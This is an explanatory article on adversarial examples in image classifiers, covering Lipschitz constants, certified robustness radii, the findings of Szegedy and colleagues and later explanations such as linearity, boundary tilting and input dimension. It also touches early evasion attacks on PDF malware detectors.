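# Adversarial Examples and the Lipschitz Sensitivity of Deep Neural Networks

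## What is an adversarial example, and what does a Lipschitz constant measure?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. Usually, an attacker starts with a photograph that the model labels correctly and alters the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the model then gives it a different label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, when they found such images for deep neural networks. The weakness is older. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists work from 2004 on fooling simple spam filters, and researchers have since built adversarial examples for speech recognition, video and malware detection. Most of the research still uses images, partly because pixel values vary continuously, which lets an attacker use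 calculus to search for a harmful change.

These networks may be too sensitive, meaning that a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output. The Lipschitz constant measures this sensitivity as the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input.

### Pixels, scores and the size of a change

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers. An image from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in all, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Two other datasets are common in this field. MNIST consists of handwritten digits in 784 grey pixels, and ImageNet has much larger photographs in a thousand classes. The three datasets differ greatly in difficulty, so a robustness figure for one is a poor guide to robustness on another. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of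 Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), the ordinary networks used as a starting point correctly labelled 99.3% of MNIST test images, 95% of those from CIFAR-10 and 78% of those from ImageNet.

A classifier is a function F that turns a list of pixel values into a list of scores (also called logits), one for each class. The predicted label is the class with the highest score, and the score margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest scores. The scores change continuously as the pixels change, but the label jumps at the decision boundary, where the top two scores tie. For this reason, "the Lipschitz constant of a classifier" always means the constant of its scores.

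To call a change small, one needs a way to measure it. Write δ for the list of changes to the pixel values. Two measures dominate:

- the ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), which is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change;
- the ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|, which is the biggest change to any single pixel value.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, set ε at 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (2026) still compares models at these budgets. Screens commonly show 256 brightness levels, so a budget of 8/255 in ℓ∞ lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to eight levels.

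The two CIFAR-10 budgets allow quite different attacks. The ℓ∞ budget lets an attacker shift all 3,072 values by 8/255, a change of ℓ2 length 1.74, which is more than three times the ℓ2 budget. The ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker move one value by half the brightness range, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids, or move every value by a little over two levels. A claim of robustness is therefore close to meaningless without a norm and a budget. Croce and colleagues chose budgets small enough that the true label should stay the same, and they treat resistance to such changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. An attacker in the physical world may instead rotate an object or put a sticker on it.

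### Attacks, defences and two ways to count

Researchers usually assume the attacker has white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the network's architecture and weights. This assumption favours the attacker, but a defence that works only while its design stays secret is weak. Knowing the architecture and weights, the attacker can compute the gradient of the network's loss (its measure of error) with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction of pixel changes that raises the loss fastest.

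Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, repeats that nudge many times and returns to the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. In the ℓ∞ version of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, each step is

x_next = Π(x + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x)),

where α is the step size and Π moves the result to the nearest allowed image. Adversarial training uses such attacks as teaching material: at each training step it generates adversarial examples and adjusts the weights to classify them correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a contest between two optimisations, in which the attacker picks the δ within budget that maximises the loss and the trainer picks the weights that minimise this worst-case loss.

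An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence it targets. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes such attacks as the de facto standard for judging a defence. One reason is gradient masking, where a defence makes the gradients useless to the attacker but does not remove the adversarial examples. PGD then fails to find them, and the network looks robust when it is not.

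Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one success, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Researchers therefore report two figures. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under the attacks tried. Certified robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a proof rules out any change of label within a stated radius. The true robust accuracy lies between them and is generally intractable to compute exactly. If the best attacks at a given radius leave 60% of images correctly classified and proofs cover 40%, the true figure is between 40% and 60%. A stronger attack can lower the empirical figure, and a better proof technique can raise the certified one, without any change to the network.

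### The Lipschitz constant

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, give the usual definition: the Lipschitz constant of F is the smallest number L such that, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖.

For a function of one variable, the Lipschitz constant L is the steepest slope anywhere on its graph. For a smooth function with many inputs and one output, L is the greatest length of its gradient (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan's 2026 survey, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*).

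The definition covers all inputs, so L is a global constant. The local Lipschitz constant is the same quantity restricted to a small region around one input. For example, x² has no finite global constant because its slope grows without limit, but between 0 and 1 its slope never exceeds 2, so its local constant there is 2. The gradient at the input is not enough to determine the local constant, since a function can be flat at one point and steep nearby. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) warn in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that relying on this gradient gives a false sense of security.

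Finding L for a network starts with its individual layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a constant vector, and applies a simple nonlinear function. The constant vector doesn't affect the Lipschitz constant, because it cancels when one output is subtracted from another. The matrix step's Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm is the largest singular value of W, called the spectral norm, which is the most that W can stretch any vector. ReLU, the most common nonlinear function, replaces negative numbers with zero. It never moves two inputs further apart, so its Lipschitz constant is 1.

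Layers run one after another, and their constants multiply. If a first layer f has constant L₁ and a second layer g has constant L₂, then

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(x′))‖ ≤ L₂ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ L₁ ‖x − x′‖.

Each inequality applies the definition of the Lipschitz constant to one layer. Repeating this step through the whole network shows that the true L is at most the product of all the layers' constants, the layer-product bound.

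The true Lipschitz constant can be much smaller than the product of the layers' spectral norms. For example, suppose the first layer triples the first coordinate of a vector and halves the second, and the second layer halves the first and triples the second. Each layer has a spectral norm of 3, so the layer-product bound is 9. Together they multiply both coordinates by 1.5, so the true constant is 1.5. The bound is exact only if each layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most. Béthune and colleagues note that computing the true constant of an ordinary network is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient general method, while the product is easy to compute but often too large to be useful.

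### From a score margin to a certified radius

If a network's Lipschitz constant L is known, the margin between its two highest class scores can be used to prove that no perturbation below a certain size changes the predicted class. Tsuzuku and colleagues derived this result for the ℓ2 norm.

Suppose the classifier chooses class y with score margin M, and an attacker adds a change δ to the input. Let the score of y change by a, and the score of some rival class by b. The rival starts at least M behind, so y stays ahead as long as b − a is less than M. Now the whole list of scores can move by at most L‖δ‖₂, and a and b are two entries of that movement, so

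a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖₂².

Within this limit the attacker closes the gap fastest by lowering the top score and raising the rival's by equal amounts, L‖δ‖₂/√2 each. The gap then shrinks by √2 L‖δ‖₂, and no allocation does better. The label therefore cannot change while √2 L‖δ‖₂ < M, which gives

certified radius = M / (√2 L).

With a score margin of 0.5 and L = 1, the radius is 0.5/1.414, or about 0.35. An input change of that length moves the scores by at most 0.35. In the worst case, the top score drops by 0.25 and the rival gains 0.25, producing a tie that no smaller change could cause.

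The proof does not depend on a particular attack, so the guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Once L is known, computing the radius takes a single run of the network. The formula depends on the norm. If both the input changes and L are measured in ℓ∞, the denominator becomes 2L. The proof shows only that the label does not change, so a confidently wrong prediction can have a large certified radius. For this reason, certified robust accuracy counts only the inputs that the network labels correctly.

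The certified radius is a lower bound on the input margin, the distance from an input to the nearest input that gets a different label. Any upper bound L on the true Lipschitz constant gives a valid radius, but a looser bound gives a smaller one. The layer-product bound gives the smallest radius, the true global constant gives a larger one, and a local constant gives the largest, provided it holds throughout the region being certified. In a small, ordinarily trained network, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that most of the difference between the certified radius and the input margin came from using a product-style bound instead of the true global constant. Their bound was about 40 times the largest slope they could find.

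### Why neither number means much alone

A large score margin alone doesn't show that a network is safe, and a large L alone doesn't show that it is vulnerable, because both depend on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the ranking of the classes the same for every possible image, so no decision boundary moves and the network is exactly as easy to fool as before. But the score margin rises from 0.5 to 5 and L from 1 to 10. The certified radius, 5/(√2 × 10), is still 0.35.

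Béthune and colleagues point out that dividing all the scores of any network by its Lipschitz constant L gives a network with constant 1 and the same boundary, accuracy and vulnerability to attack. A small Lipschitz constant is therefore not evidence of robustness by itself, because only the ratio of the margin to the constant matters.

Cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers, falls as score margins grow. On images it already classifies correctly, a network can lower the loss further just by scaling up its scores. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization (2023)* points out that a larger score margin need not mean a larger margin in input space. A cap on L limits how much the network can widen its score margins by scaling, so a margin of a given size guarantees a known minimum distance from the decision boundary.

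*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with a known Lipschitz constant, shows the effect on a single CIFAR-10 image. It compares a ResNet-56, a conventional 56-layer image network, with a 1-Lipschitz network, which is built so that L cannot exceed 1. The ResNet's score margin at the image was 10.2, but a change with an ℓ2 size of about 0.07 was enough to erase it. Spread evenly over the image, that change alters each pixel value by a third of one brightness level. The 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24, which by the formula corresponds to a score margin of only 0.34.

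The ResNet thus had a score margin thirty times larger than the other network's, but lost its label at less than a third of the distance. The certificate's inequality implies that the ResNet's Lipschitz constant is at least about 100, since its score margin of 10.2 vanished within a distance of 0.07. Comparing the two distances favours the ResNet, because its label does change at 0.07, which makes its input margin at most 0.07, while the other network's label provably cannot change within 0.24, and its input margin may well be greater. Even so, 0.24 is less than half of the 0.5 that RobustBench allows an ℓ2 attacker, so the certificate does not guarantee this image's label against an attack of that size.

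## What did Szegedy and colleagues find?

Szegedy and colleagues came across adversarial examples while trying to understand what image networks learn. Biggio and Roli (2017) recount in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, that the group looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label, and expected a different background or a reshaped object. The changes they found were instead almost invisible.

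In a paper presented at a conference in 2014, Szegedy and colleagues reported two findings. The first concerns hidden units, the intermediate values that a network computes on the way to its scores. Researchers often interpreted a unit by collecting the images that excite it most. Szegedy and colleagues found that a random combination of units picks out equally coherent sets of images, which suggests that the meaning lies in the layer as a whole. The second finding is that a network that classifies new photographs well can still mislabel a photograph it had classified correctly after an imperceptible change to it. This contradicted an assumption that had seemed safe.

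### Searching for the smallest change

Suppose a network labels an image x correctly, and pick some wrong label l. The closest image with that label is x + δ, where δ solves this problem:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ such that x + δ gets the label l and all its pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

The limit on pixel values, called a box constraint, keeps the result a valid image. The search changes only the pixels and leaves the network's weights fixed.

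Calculus is little help in hitting an exact label, because labels jump. Szegedy and colleagues therefore solved an easier problem:

minimise c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, l), with all pixel values between 0 and 1.

The loss is low when the network favours l, and the positive constant c sets the penalty for moving away from x. To solve this, they used L-BFGS, a standard method that estimates a function's curvature from the gradients at recent steps.

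Szegedy and colleagues choose the minimum c that works, which looks like a mistake. Because c multiplies the distance, a larger c gives a smaller change, so the best choice is the largest c that still produces the label l. In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) multiply the loss by the constant instead, which makes the smallest working value the right one. They double the constant until the attack succeeds, then approximate the threshold by repeatedly halving the interval between a value that fails and one that works.

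The method would find the closest adversarial example if the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the search may miss a closer example. The distances below are therefore upper limits on the input margin.

### How small the changes were

The search found an adversarial example for every image the group tried. They attacked small MNIST networks, AlexNet (the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition) and QuocNet, a network with about a billion weights trained on unlabelled YouTube images.

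They measured distortion as the root mean square change in pixel values, which is the square root of the average squared change. For AlexNet, the distortion averaged 0.0065 over 64 images, or about 1.7 of the 256 brightness levels. AlexNet labelled every altered picture shown in the paper an ostrich. The MNIST networks needed larger changes of around 0.06, or 15 levels.

The order reverses when the distortions are measured by ℓ2 length. A distortion of 0.06 over 784 pixels has length 1.7, while 0.0065 over AlexNet's roughly 155,000 input values has length 2.6. The AlexNet change is harder to see because it is spread over about two hundred times as many values.

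The group compared six MNIST models. Three are linear classifiers, which compute scores directly from the pixels, trained with different amounts of weight decay (λ), a penalty on large weights. Two are networks with two hidden layers of sigmoid units, which apply a smooth S-shaped function. The last is a linear classifier on top of 400 features learned without labels by an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input.

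| Model | Test error | Average minimum distortion | Training-set error, unaltered | Same, with Gaussian noise of 0.1 | Same, altered to fool the 100-unit sigmoid network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, λ = 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 6.7% | 5.0% | 28.9% |
| Linear, λ = 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 | 10% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Linear, λ = 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 21.2% | 18.3% | 21.1% |
| Sigmoid, 100 units per layer | 1.64% | 0.058 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
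| Sigmoid, 200 units per layer | 1.54% | 0.065 | 0% | 0% | 6.6% |
| Autoencoder features | 1.9% | 0.086 | 0.57% | 0.8% | 2.0% |

Linear classifiers also have adversarial examples, so depth is not necessary for them to occur. Heavy weight decay more than doubled the distortion needed to fool a linear classifier, from 0.062 to 0.14, but it also raised the test error from 7.4% to 20%. Higher accuracy did not always come with lower resistance, though. The autoencoder model in the table was far more accurate than any of the linear classifiers and needed more distortion to fool than the least regularised one.

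### Noise and transfer

The direction of a change evidently matters much more than its size, since random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones do almost nothing. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in the two sigmoid networks, although smaller adversarial distortions fooled them on every image. With a standard deviation of 1, the digits are hardly readable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right.

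More surprisingly, adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, which researchers call transfer. This should not happen if the examples exploit accidents of one training run. Szegedy and colleagues reported that a "relatively large fraction" transferred, but their figures need to be compared with each model's error on unaltered images. The linear classifier with λ = 1 misclassified 21.1% of the images altered for the 100-unit network and 21.2% with no alteration, so its result does not show transfer. The linear classifier with the least weight decay does show it, with error rising from 6.7% to 28.9%. Between the two sigmoid networks, error rose from zero to 6.6% in one direction and 20.3% in the other.

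The examples that transferred best to the sigmoid networks came from the linear classifier with λ = 1, and fooled those networks 47% to 48% of the time. But these examples had more than twice the distortion that the sigmoid networks' own examples needed, which probably explains part of their success.

In a second experiment, the group split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves, trained two sigmoid networks of different shapes on one half and a third network on the other, and then altered the test images to cause errors in each network. With the smallest changes that worked, networks trained on one half misclassified 5.1% to 8.2% of the images altered for networks trained on the other, a modest increase over the ordinary test error of about 2%. When the group enlarged the same changes from about 0.06 to 0.1 (an increase of two thirds, though the paper gives 40%), the error rate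 rose to between 22% and 50%. Gaussian noise of that size left the error below 3%.

The jump makes sense because a minimal adversarial example lies just across one network's decision boundary, and a slightly different boundary can leave it on the correct side. Pushing the example further in the same direction crosses the second boundary too. Networks trained on entirely different images thus shared at least some of the directions in which they were vulnerable, which later researchers tried to explain. All these tests used small, non-convolutional MNIST models, and the paper has no transfer figures for AlexNet.

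### The bounds on AlexNet's layers

To explain the sensitivity, Szegedy and colleagues bounded the Lipschitz constant of each layer of AlexNet and noted that the product of these bounds is an upper bound for the whole network. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, believe this was the first upper bound on a neural network's Lipschitz constant.

For a fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input, the bound is simply the spectral norm of the weight matrix. Convolutional layers take more work. Such a layer slides the same small filters across the image, and the matrix for the whole operation is enormous. The Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves, breaks it into manageable pieces. A convolution can rescale each wave and mix the channels (the layer's parallel input images), but it does not turn one frequency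 into another. Each frequency ξ therefore has its own small matrix A(ξ), with a row for every output channel and a column for every input channel, and

‖W‖ = the largest spectral norm of A(ξ) over all frequencies ξ.

AlexNet's first layer has a stride of 4, so it applies its filters only at every fourth position in each direction. This makes groups of 4² = 16 frequencies indistinguishable, so A(ξ) has 16 columns per input channel instead of one.

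The paper's formula seems to get the scale wrong in this case. A filter that copies one pixel at every fourth position can preserve the length of a change but never increase it, so its norm is 1, whereas the formula gives 1/4. If the group computed the first layer's bound from the formula as printed, the true value is four times as large.

ReLU leaves the product unchanged because its Lipschitz constant is 1. The paper assigns the same constant to max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window. This is correct when the windows do not overlap, but AlexNet's windows overlap, so one value can reach up to four outputs and the constant can be as high as 2.

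The published bounds are 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected ones. Their product is about 790,000. That figure leaves out AlexNet's normalisation layers, which rescale values by their overall size and could raise or lower the product, depending on their settings.

The average AlexNet distortion had an ℓ2 length of 2.6, so a bound of 790,000 allows the scores to move by about two million. For comparison, the ResNet-56 that Brau and colleagues examined had a score margin of 10.2. With a margin of 10 and L = 790,000, the formula M/(√2 L) gives a certified radius of about 0.000009. Changing a single colour value by one brightness level moves the image by 0.004, more than 400 times that radius, so the certificate covers no altered image that an ordinary 8-bit file could store.

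Later measurements suggest that 790,000 is a large overestimate. Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, repeated the layer calculation on another trained copy of AlexNet, without normalisation layers, and got a product of 2,510 for the convolutional layers. They then computed local constants at 500 ImageNet images. Close to a given image, ReLU and max-pooling let a fixed set of values through and block the rest, so the network acts as a single matrix whose largest singular value can be computed. The local constants lay between 0.2 and 1.6, at least 1,500 times below the product. The network may be steeper away from those 500 images, so these results do not settle the global constant, but they do show that the product is a poor guide to the slope near real photographs.

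Szegedy and colleagues wrote that small Lipschitz bounds guarantee that no adversarial examples can appear, but large bounds do not automatically mean that such examples exist. They also noted that the bounds do not explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

The guarantee for small bounds holds only when the bounds are small relative to the score margin. Scale also undermines Szegedy and colleagues' remark that instability can appear as early as the first convolutional layer, where the bound is 2.75. In a plain ReLU network, dividing such a layer's weights and biases by 2.75 and multiplying the next layer's weights by 2.75 lowers the first layer's bound to 1 without changing the function the network computes. We can therefore learn little from a single layer's bound alone.

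### Discontinuity and pockets

The abstract describes the mappings that networks learn as "fairly discontinuous". Strictly, this is wrong, because the group's own layer bounds prove that the scores are continuous. Only the label changes discontinuously, as it does in any classifier that uses more than one label, whether or not it is robust. A better description is that the scores change steeply enough, relative to their margins, for a decision boundary to lie very close to the image.

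Szegedy and colleagues also tentatively suggested that adversarial examples form low-probability "pockets", distributed like the rational numbers. They would be so rare that a random test set never contains one, but so dense that one lies next to virtually every test image. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, built a toy classifier that works this way. It sorts numbers into positive and negative but gets every rational number wrong. It is right with probability 1 on a randomly chosen real number, yet every number has errors arbitrarily close to it. Tanay and Griffin ask why training would produce such a rule. Szegedy and colleagues' only explanation is the high nonlinearity of deep networks.

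The comparison cannot be literally true of these networks. Any image whose top score is strictly higher than the others has a positive certified radius, within which every image gets the same label. This also applies to an adversarial image whose top score is for the wrong class, so all images close enough to it get the same wrong label.

Experiments support this. Tabacof and Valle added random noise to adversarial images and found that the noise had to be considerably stronger than the original adversarial distortion to move the images out of the wrong region, especially on ImageNet. The regions around the original images were even more stable. Szegedy himself soon gave up the picture. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy moved images steadily along an adversarial direction and found long unbroken stretches of wrong labels. They also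 argued that errors confined to very precise points were unlikely to be shared by several networks. A more modest version of the idea survives, since random noise rarely finds adversarial examples but a directed search found one near every image tested.

### An earlier discovery in computer security

Biggio, Corona and colleagues had already used gradients to fool nonlinear classifiers, including small neural networks, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013). They worked independently and started from security, asking how a criminal might get malware past a detector. Their attack minimizes the classifier's score for "malicious" while staying within a fixed distance of the original input. This is essentially projected gradient descent.

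Their main test used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, which the classifiers judged by how often certain keywords occurred. Deleting content could break a file, so the attacker could only add keywords. Five to ten additions were enough to get almost every malicious file past a linear classifier. An attacker without access to the detector did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files labelled by the detector and attacking the substitute. This was an early case of transfer, and Biggio and Roli consider it the first experiment to show transfer.

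Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions in the networks' output, where the gradient is close to zero and the attack stalls. Adding a term that pulled the file towards known harmless files let the attack make progress again. The apparent robustness was an early instance of what researchers now call gradient masking.

The two groups also asked different questions. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that alters a label, which measures how sensitive a classifier is. Biggio and Roli argue that security tests should let the attack continue past the decision boundary to a confident error, because an attacker with a fixed limit on changes has no reason to stop at the boundary. The 2013 paper did not show that imperceptible changes defeat large image networks. In its MNIST demonstration, the attack made a linear classifier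 label a 3 as a 7 with a total change of up to 5,000 brightness levels.

### Two proposed remedies

Biggio and colleagues had suggested adding attack samples to the training data, and Szegedy and colleagues tried a version of this on MNIST. They mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the training set and continually replaced some of them with new ones made against the current network. The 100-unit sigmoid network reached a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% using weight decay alone and about 1.3% using dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

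The improvement appeared only when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers and trained the layers above on the results. Examples made for the higher layers seemed to help most. These figures are all for ordinary test images, and Szegedy and colleagues did not report whether the retrained network was harder to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues later attributed the lack of more extensive experiments partly to the computation needed to run L-BFGS for every example.

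Szegedy and colleagues also suggested adding a term to the training loss that penalizes each layer's bound, so that the network would learn to keep its layers from stretching their inputs too far. They hoped mainly to improve accuracy on new images. They did not test the idea, but later researchers built such penalties and tried them against attacks.

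## Why can a tiny change to an input move the output so far?

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that deep networks are easy to fool because they are too nonlinear. A year later Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the opposite, that the networks behave too much like linear functions. Most later explanations are extensions of this idea or objections to it, and they differ mainly on whether the cause is the network, its training or the data.

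### Many small changes add up

A linear score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Take a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, and suppose that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who may change each value by one brightness level, 1/255, can raise the values with positive weights and lower the others. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

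150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

If the attacker chooses the signs at random, most of the changes cancel out. The sum of n random signs typically grows with √n, so the shift is only about 388 × 0.01/255, or 0.015. Both changes have the same ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, but the random one moves the score only about 1/388 as far.

Changing each pixel by up to ε can move a linear score by as much as εmn, where n is the number of pixels and m is the average size of a weight. Random noise moves the score little because it rarely lines up with the weights, and for the same reason, training on noisy images does little to protect a network from attack. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on images with random noise as large as the attack, the networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial images, about as many as networks trained without the noise.

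Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they come close. ReLU is a straight line on either side of zero, and designers keep sigmoid units in their nearly straight middle range because such networks are easier to train. If the network is almost linear near an image, its gradient there plays the role of the weights, and one gradient computation gives the attack:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x).

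This is the fast gradient sign method, which amounts to a single full-size step of PGD. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it raised the error of a shallow linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, to 89.4%. This ε is a change of 64 brightness levels, which is plainly visible, although people can still read the digits. On ImageNet, changing each value by about one brightness level altered the label that GoogLeNet, a deep convolutional network, gave to a photograph of a panda.

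The linear account also suggests why adversarial examples transfer between models, which the layer bounds left unexplained. An attack works in any direction that lines up well enough with the gradient, and networks that learn similar weights from the same task will share many such directions. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a maxout network and a shallow linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit made for the maxout network, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. An RBF network, which responds only to inputs near stored points, gave the same wrong answer as the maxout network in 54.3% of their shared errors. That is far above the one in nine expected by chance, so part of the agreement may reflect which digits look alike.

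A ReLU network is exactly linear only within small regions of input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that images and their fast-gradient versions lie in different regions, and that the attack direction crosses more region boundaries than a random direction does. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation, which seems too strong, because the output can stay nearly linear along a path that crosses many boundaries if the slope changes little at each one. A more serious difficulty for the linear explanation is that training against the one-step attack produces networks that resist one step but can still be fooled by several, as *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) points out. In those networks, the gradient at the image is a poor predictor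 of how the output changes nearby.

### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin object that the formula εmn leaves out the size of the score itself, which also grows with the number of inputs. Suppose the pixel values in the example above are around 0.5 and all the weights have the same sign. The score is then about 750, and a shift of 5.9 hardly matters. If the signs of the weights bear no relation to the image, the contributions cancel and the score is typically about 2 in magnitude, so the same shift easily reverses its sign. A classifier with many inputs is therefore fragile only if its weights also align poorly with the images.

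To test whether having more inputs makes a classifier easier to fool, Tanay and Griffin trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s, once on 28 × 28 images and once on the same digits enlarged to 200 × 200. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took a change of ℓ2 length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. The classifier for the large images was therefore no easier to fool, even though it had about fifty times as many inputs.

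Their own explanation starts from the fact that images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. For instance, neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so the strength of a fine checkerboard pattern differs little from one photograph to the next. A decision boundary can tilt far towards a direction in which images hardly vary and still separate the classes, because the images vary too little in that direction to end up on the wrong side. But the tilt brings the boundary close to all the images.

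Suppose the data have variance 1 along an informative direction and one millionth along a thin one. Tanay and Griffin calculate that turning the classifier's weights towards the thin direction, from 9° to 81° away from the informative one, changes the label of only 0.2% of the data. The same turn reduces the distance to the boundary by a factor of more than six, because that distance is proportional to the cosine of the angle.

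*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) attributes strong tilting of the decision boundary to overfitting. In its experiments, linear classifiers with little regularisation tilted a lot, while heavily regularised ones stayed close to the boundary halfway between the class averages. Some tilt may still be useful, because a direction in which the data vary little can carry information about the label. The evidence for deep networks is indirect. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) reports that attacks on adversarially trained networks stay closer to the set of natural images, and conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt.

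### The size of the image

How badly do a network's weights line up with its inputs in practice? Before training they are random, so the alignment is as poor as in the coin-toss case. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, worked out what follows. Engineers usually give the initial weights a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs, which keeps signals at a steady size from layer to layer. A unit connected to d pixels thus has weights of size about 1/√d, and an aligned attack shifts its output by

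ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d,

while the output itself stays about the same size. Quadrupling an image's width and height multiplies d by 16 and the shift by four. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth in proportion to d because they held the size of the weights fixed.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the same √d growth for deep ReLU networks with fully connected and convolutional layers, almost regardless of architecture, though average pooling weakens the effect. The proof assumes that the weights have mean zero and the usual initial variance, that they are independent between layers, and that each ReLU switches off half its inputs whatever the weights are. Training breaks these assumptions, and the theorem doesn't cover residual connections, the shortcuts around layers that many modern networks use.

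The group therefore enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to as many as 256 by copying pixels, and trained a convolutional network at each size. Accuracy stayed the same, but the sum of the gradient's absolute values grew with √d, and the networks became easier to fool. Copied pixels add no information and make the classes no harder to separate, so the added vulnerability comes from the networks, not the images. Adversarial training weakened the dependence on image size and eventually removed it, at about the point where accuracy began to fall.

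*Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) achieved the same with ordinary weight decay and little or no loss of accuracy. It also identified batch normalisation, a common component that rescales each unit's values using averages over a batch of training images, as a cause of the vulnerability. Adding it to a fully connected network changed ordinary accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, but lowered accuracy under a repeated gradient attack by about 44 points. The √d growth thus seems to result from common training choices whose effect other choices can undo, which fits Tanay and Griffin's result with regularised linear classifiers.

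### Networks with random weights

A steep gradient at an image does not prove that an adversarial example exists nearby, because the function might flatten out before the label changes. A series of theorems rules out this flattening for networks with random weights and a single output whose sign gives the label.

The simplest case is a random linear score w·x. Its terms mostly cancel, so the score is only about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d, while its slope is ‖w‖. Dividing the score by the slope gives the distance from x to the decision boundary, which is about ‖x‖/√d. For the photograph with 150,528 values, that is about 0.26% of ‖x‖.

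Bubeck and colleagues show that random two-layer networks behave in nearly the same way. If the input has length √d, then up to constant factors:

- the output has size 1;
- the gradient has length 1;
- the gradient changes by at most about 1/√d for each unit of distance.

The function is almost linear over the short distance needed to bring the output to zero, so one gradient step of roughly unit length flips the sign. ReLU networks have kinks instead of curving smoothly, so Bubeck and colleagues directly bound how much the network's gradient changes. For these networks, moving in the same direction flips the sign for almost any input.

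Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first theorem of this kind in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ^2 Adversarial Perturbations*. Their proof requires each layer to be much narrower than the one before. In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) extended the result to any fixed number of layers, as long as no layer is exponentially wider than another. In *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, Montanari and Wu (2022) removed the limit on width. Their proof requires the function to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction.

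Bartlett and colleagues also proved that a random ReLU network can compute almost the same output for every input if its depth grows as a power of d. Such a network has no adversarial examples, but it is useless as a classifier.

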